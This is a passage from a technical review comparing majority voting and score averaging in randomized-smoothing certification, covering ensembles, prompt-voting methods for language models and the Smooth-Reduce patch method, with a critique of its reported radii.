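which falls from 1 towards ζ as k grows. With ζ = 0.5 and ten networks, the factor is 0.55.

If the gap between two classes is Gaussian over the noise, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a single network has a vote share of Φ(1), or 0.84, and a certified radius of σ. If the ten networks have the same mean gap, averaging them cuts the standard deviation to 0.74, which raises the vote share to 0.91 and the radius to 1.35σ. Running ten times as many noisy copies through one network would take the same compute but would only measure the share of 0.84 more precisely. If the mean gap favours the wrong class, averaging instead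 concentrates the votes on the wrong label.

Horváth and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture and training differed enough for ensembling to help if they started from different random seeds. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had average certified radii 5% to 21% larger than those of their strongest members.

The inner step can also be a vote over prompts. *CR-UTP* (2024) masks words in the input to a language model, uses several prompts to get labels from the model, and returns the label that most prompts give. It treats the prompts together as one base classifier, so its certificate still applies. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to protect models that rank documents. Neither method is designed to test whether votes or averages work better over the masked copies.

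### Averaging patches before the vote

*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) gets the effect of an ensemble from a single network by running it on overlapping patches of the image. For CIFAR-10, the method enlarges each image from 32 to 36 pixels a side and cuts out 25 patches of the original size. The network scores every noisy patch, and the method takes either the mean or the maximum score for each class. The class with the highest combined score then receives one vote, so the outer rule is again a hard vote.

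In reported tests on 500 images with SmoothAdv networks, the mean beat the maximum at every noise level. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 1.19 for ordinary smoothing, 2.04 for the maximum and 2.67 for the mean. The corresponding figures on ImageNet were 2.20, 2.61 and 2.93.

These radii look too large, probably because the printed algorithm draws separate noise for every patch but uses the radius formula for a single noise vector. Suppose the logit gap is linear and the image lies at distance m from the boundary. Averaging k patches with independent noise reduces the noise in the gap from σ to σ/√k, so the vote share is Φ(m√k/σ) and the formula returns a radius of m√k. But an attacker still needs to move the image only a distance m to cross the boundary, because one change to the image shifts all the patches together.

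With 25 patches, the formula could therefore overstate the radius by a factor of about five, which would eliminate the reported gain. Adding noise once to the whole image and then cutting the patches would avoid the problem. The mean's lead over the maximum may also come partly from this effect, because averaging cancels the independent noise.

The lower abstention rates don't depend on the radius formula. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing abstained on 26% of images, compared with 11% when using the maximum and 3% when using the mean. Joshi and colleagues suggest that taking the maximum can repeatedly select the same bad patch, while averaging dilutes its effect. They did not test attacks designed for their method.

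### Where each rule should do better

Averaging should have a small advantage with few copies because it can use the margins to decide between two copies that disagree, where a vote would tie. Suppose the logit gap between two classes follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean is half its standard deviation. A vote over five copies then picks the right class 83% of the time, and averaging the five gaps does so 87% of the time. With 100 copies, both are almost always right. Averaging softmax scores behaves like averaging gaps when the scores are moderate and like voting when they are extreme. If the gaps have occasional extreme values, voting can be more accurate than averaging them. The text experiments all used 100 copies, so they don't test whether averaging is better with few copies. Its small lead inside Horváth and colleagues' ensembles fits that prediction, but those averages are over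 networks, not copies.

Adding more copies can't resolve a disagreement between the two rules like the one in the ten-copy example. Votes should do better there if the network is confidently wrong on a minority of copies. The third network in Devvrit and colleagues' experiment is a tested example of this effect, but across different networks rather than noisy copies.

Overconfidence on every noisy copy matters much less, because scores near 0 and 1 make the soft average nearly a hard vote. Underconfidence on every copy also need not change the label, but it shrinks the soft average's certified radius. If the margins are small but informative, averaging should choose better labels than voting. One could test this by varying β on a fixed network and measuring accuracy under both rules, which Zhai and colleagues did not do in their β sweep.

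Many similar classes should favour averaging, since a vote discards second choices. Suppose a photograph shows a husky and the noisy copies have these scores:

| Copies | Cat | Husky | Malamute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 33 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The hard vote picks "cat", with 35 votes against 33 and 32, because the two dog breeds split the rest. The mean scores are 0.24 for "cat", 0.40 for "husky" and 0.36 for "malamute", so the soft average correctly picks "husky". Cohen and colleagues' finding that one runner-up usually takes most of the votes that don't go to the winner suggests that such splits are uncommon, even on ImageNet. The text comparisons can't show how much these splits matter, since none of the four datasets has more than four classes.
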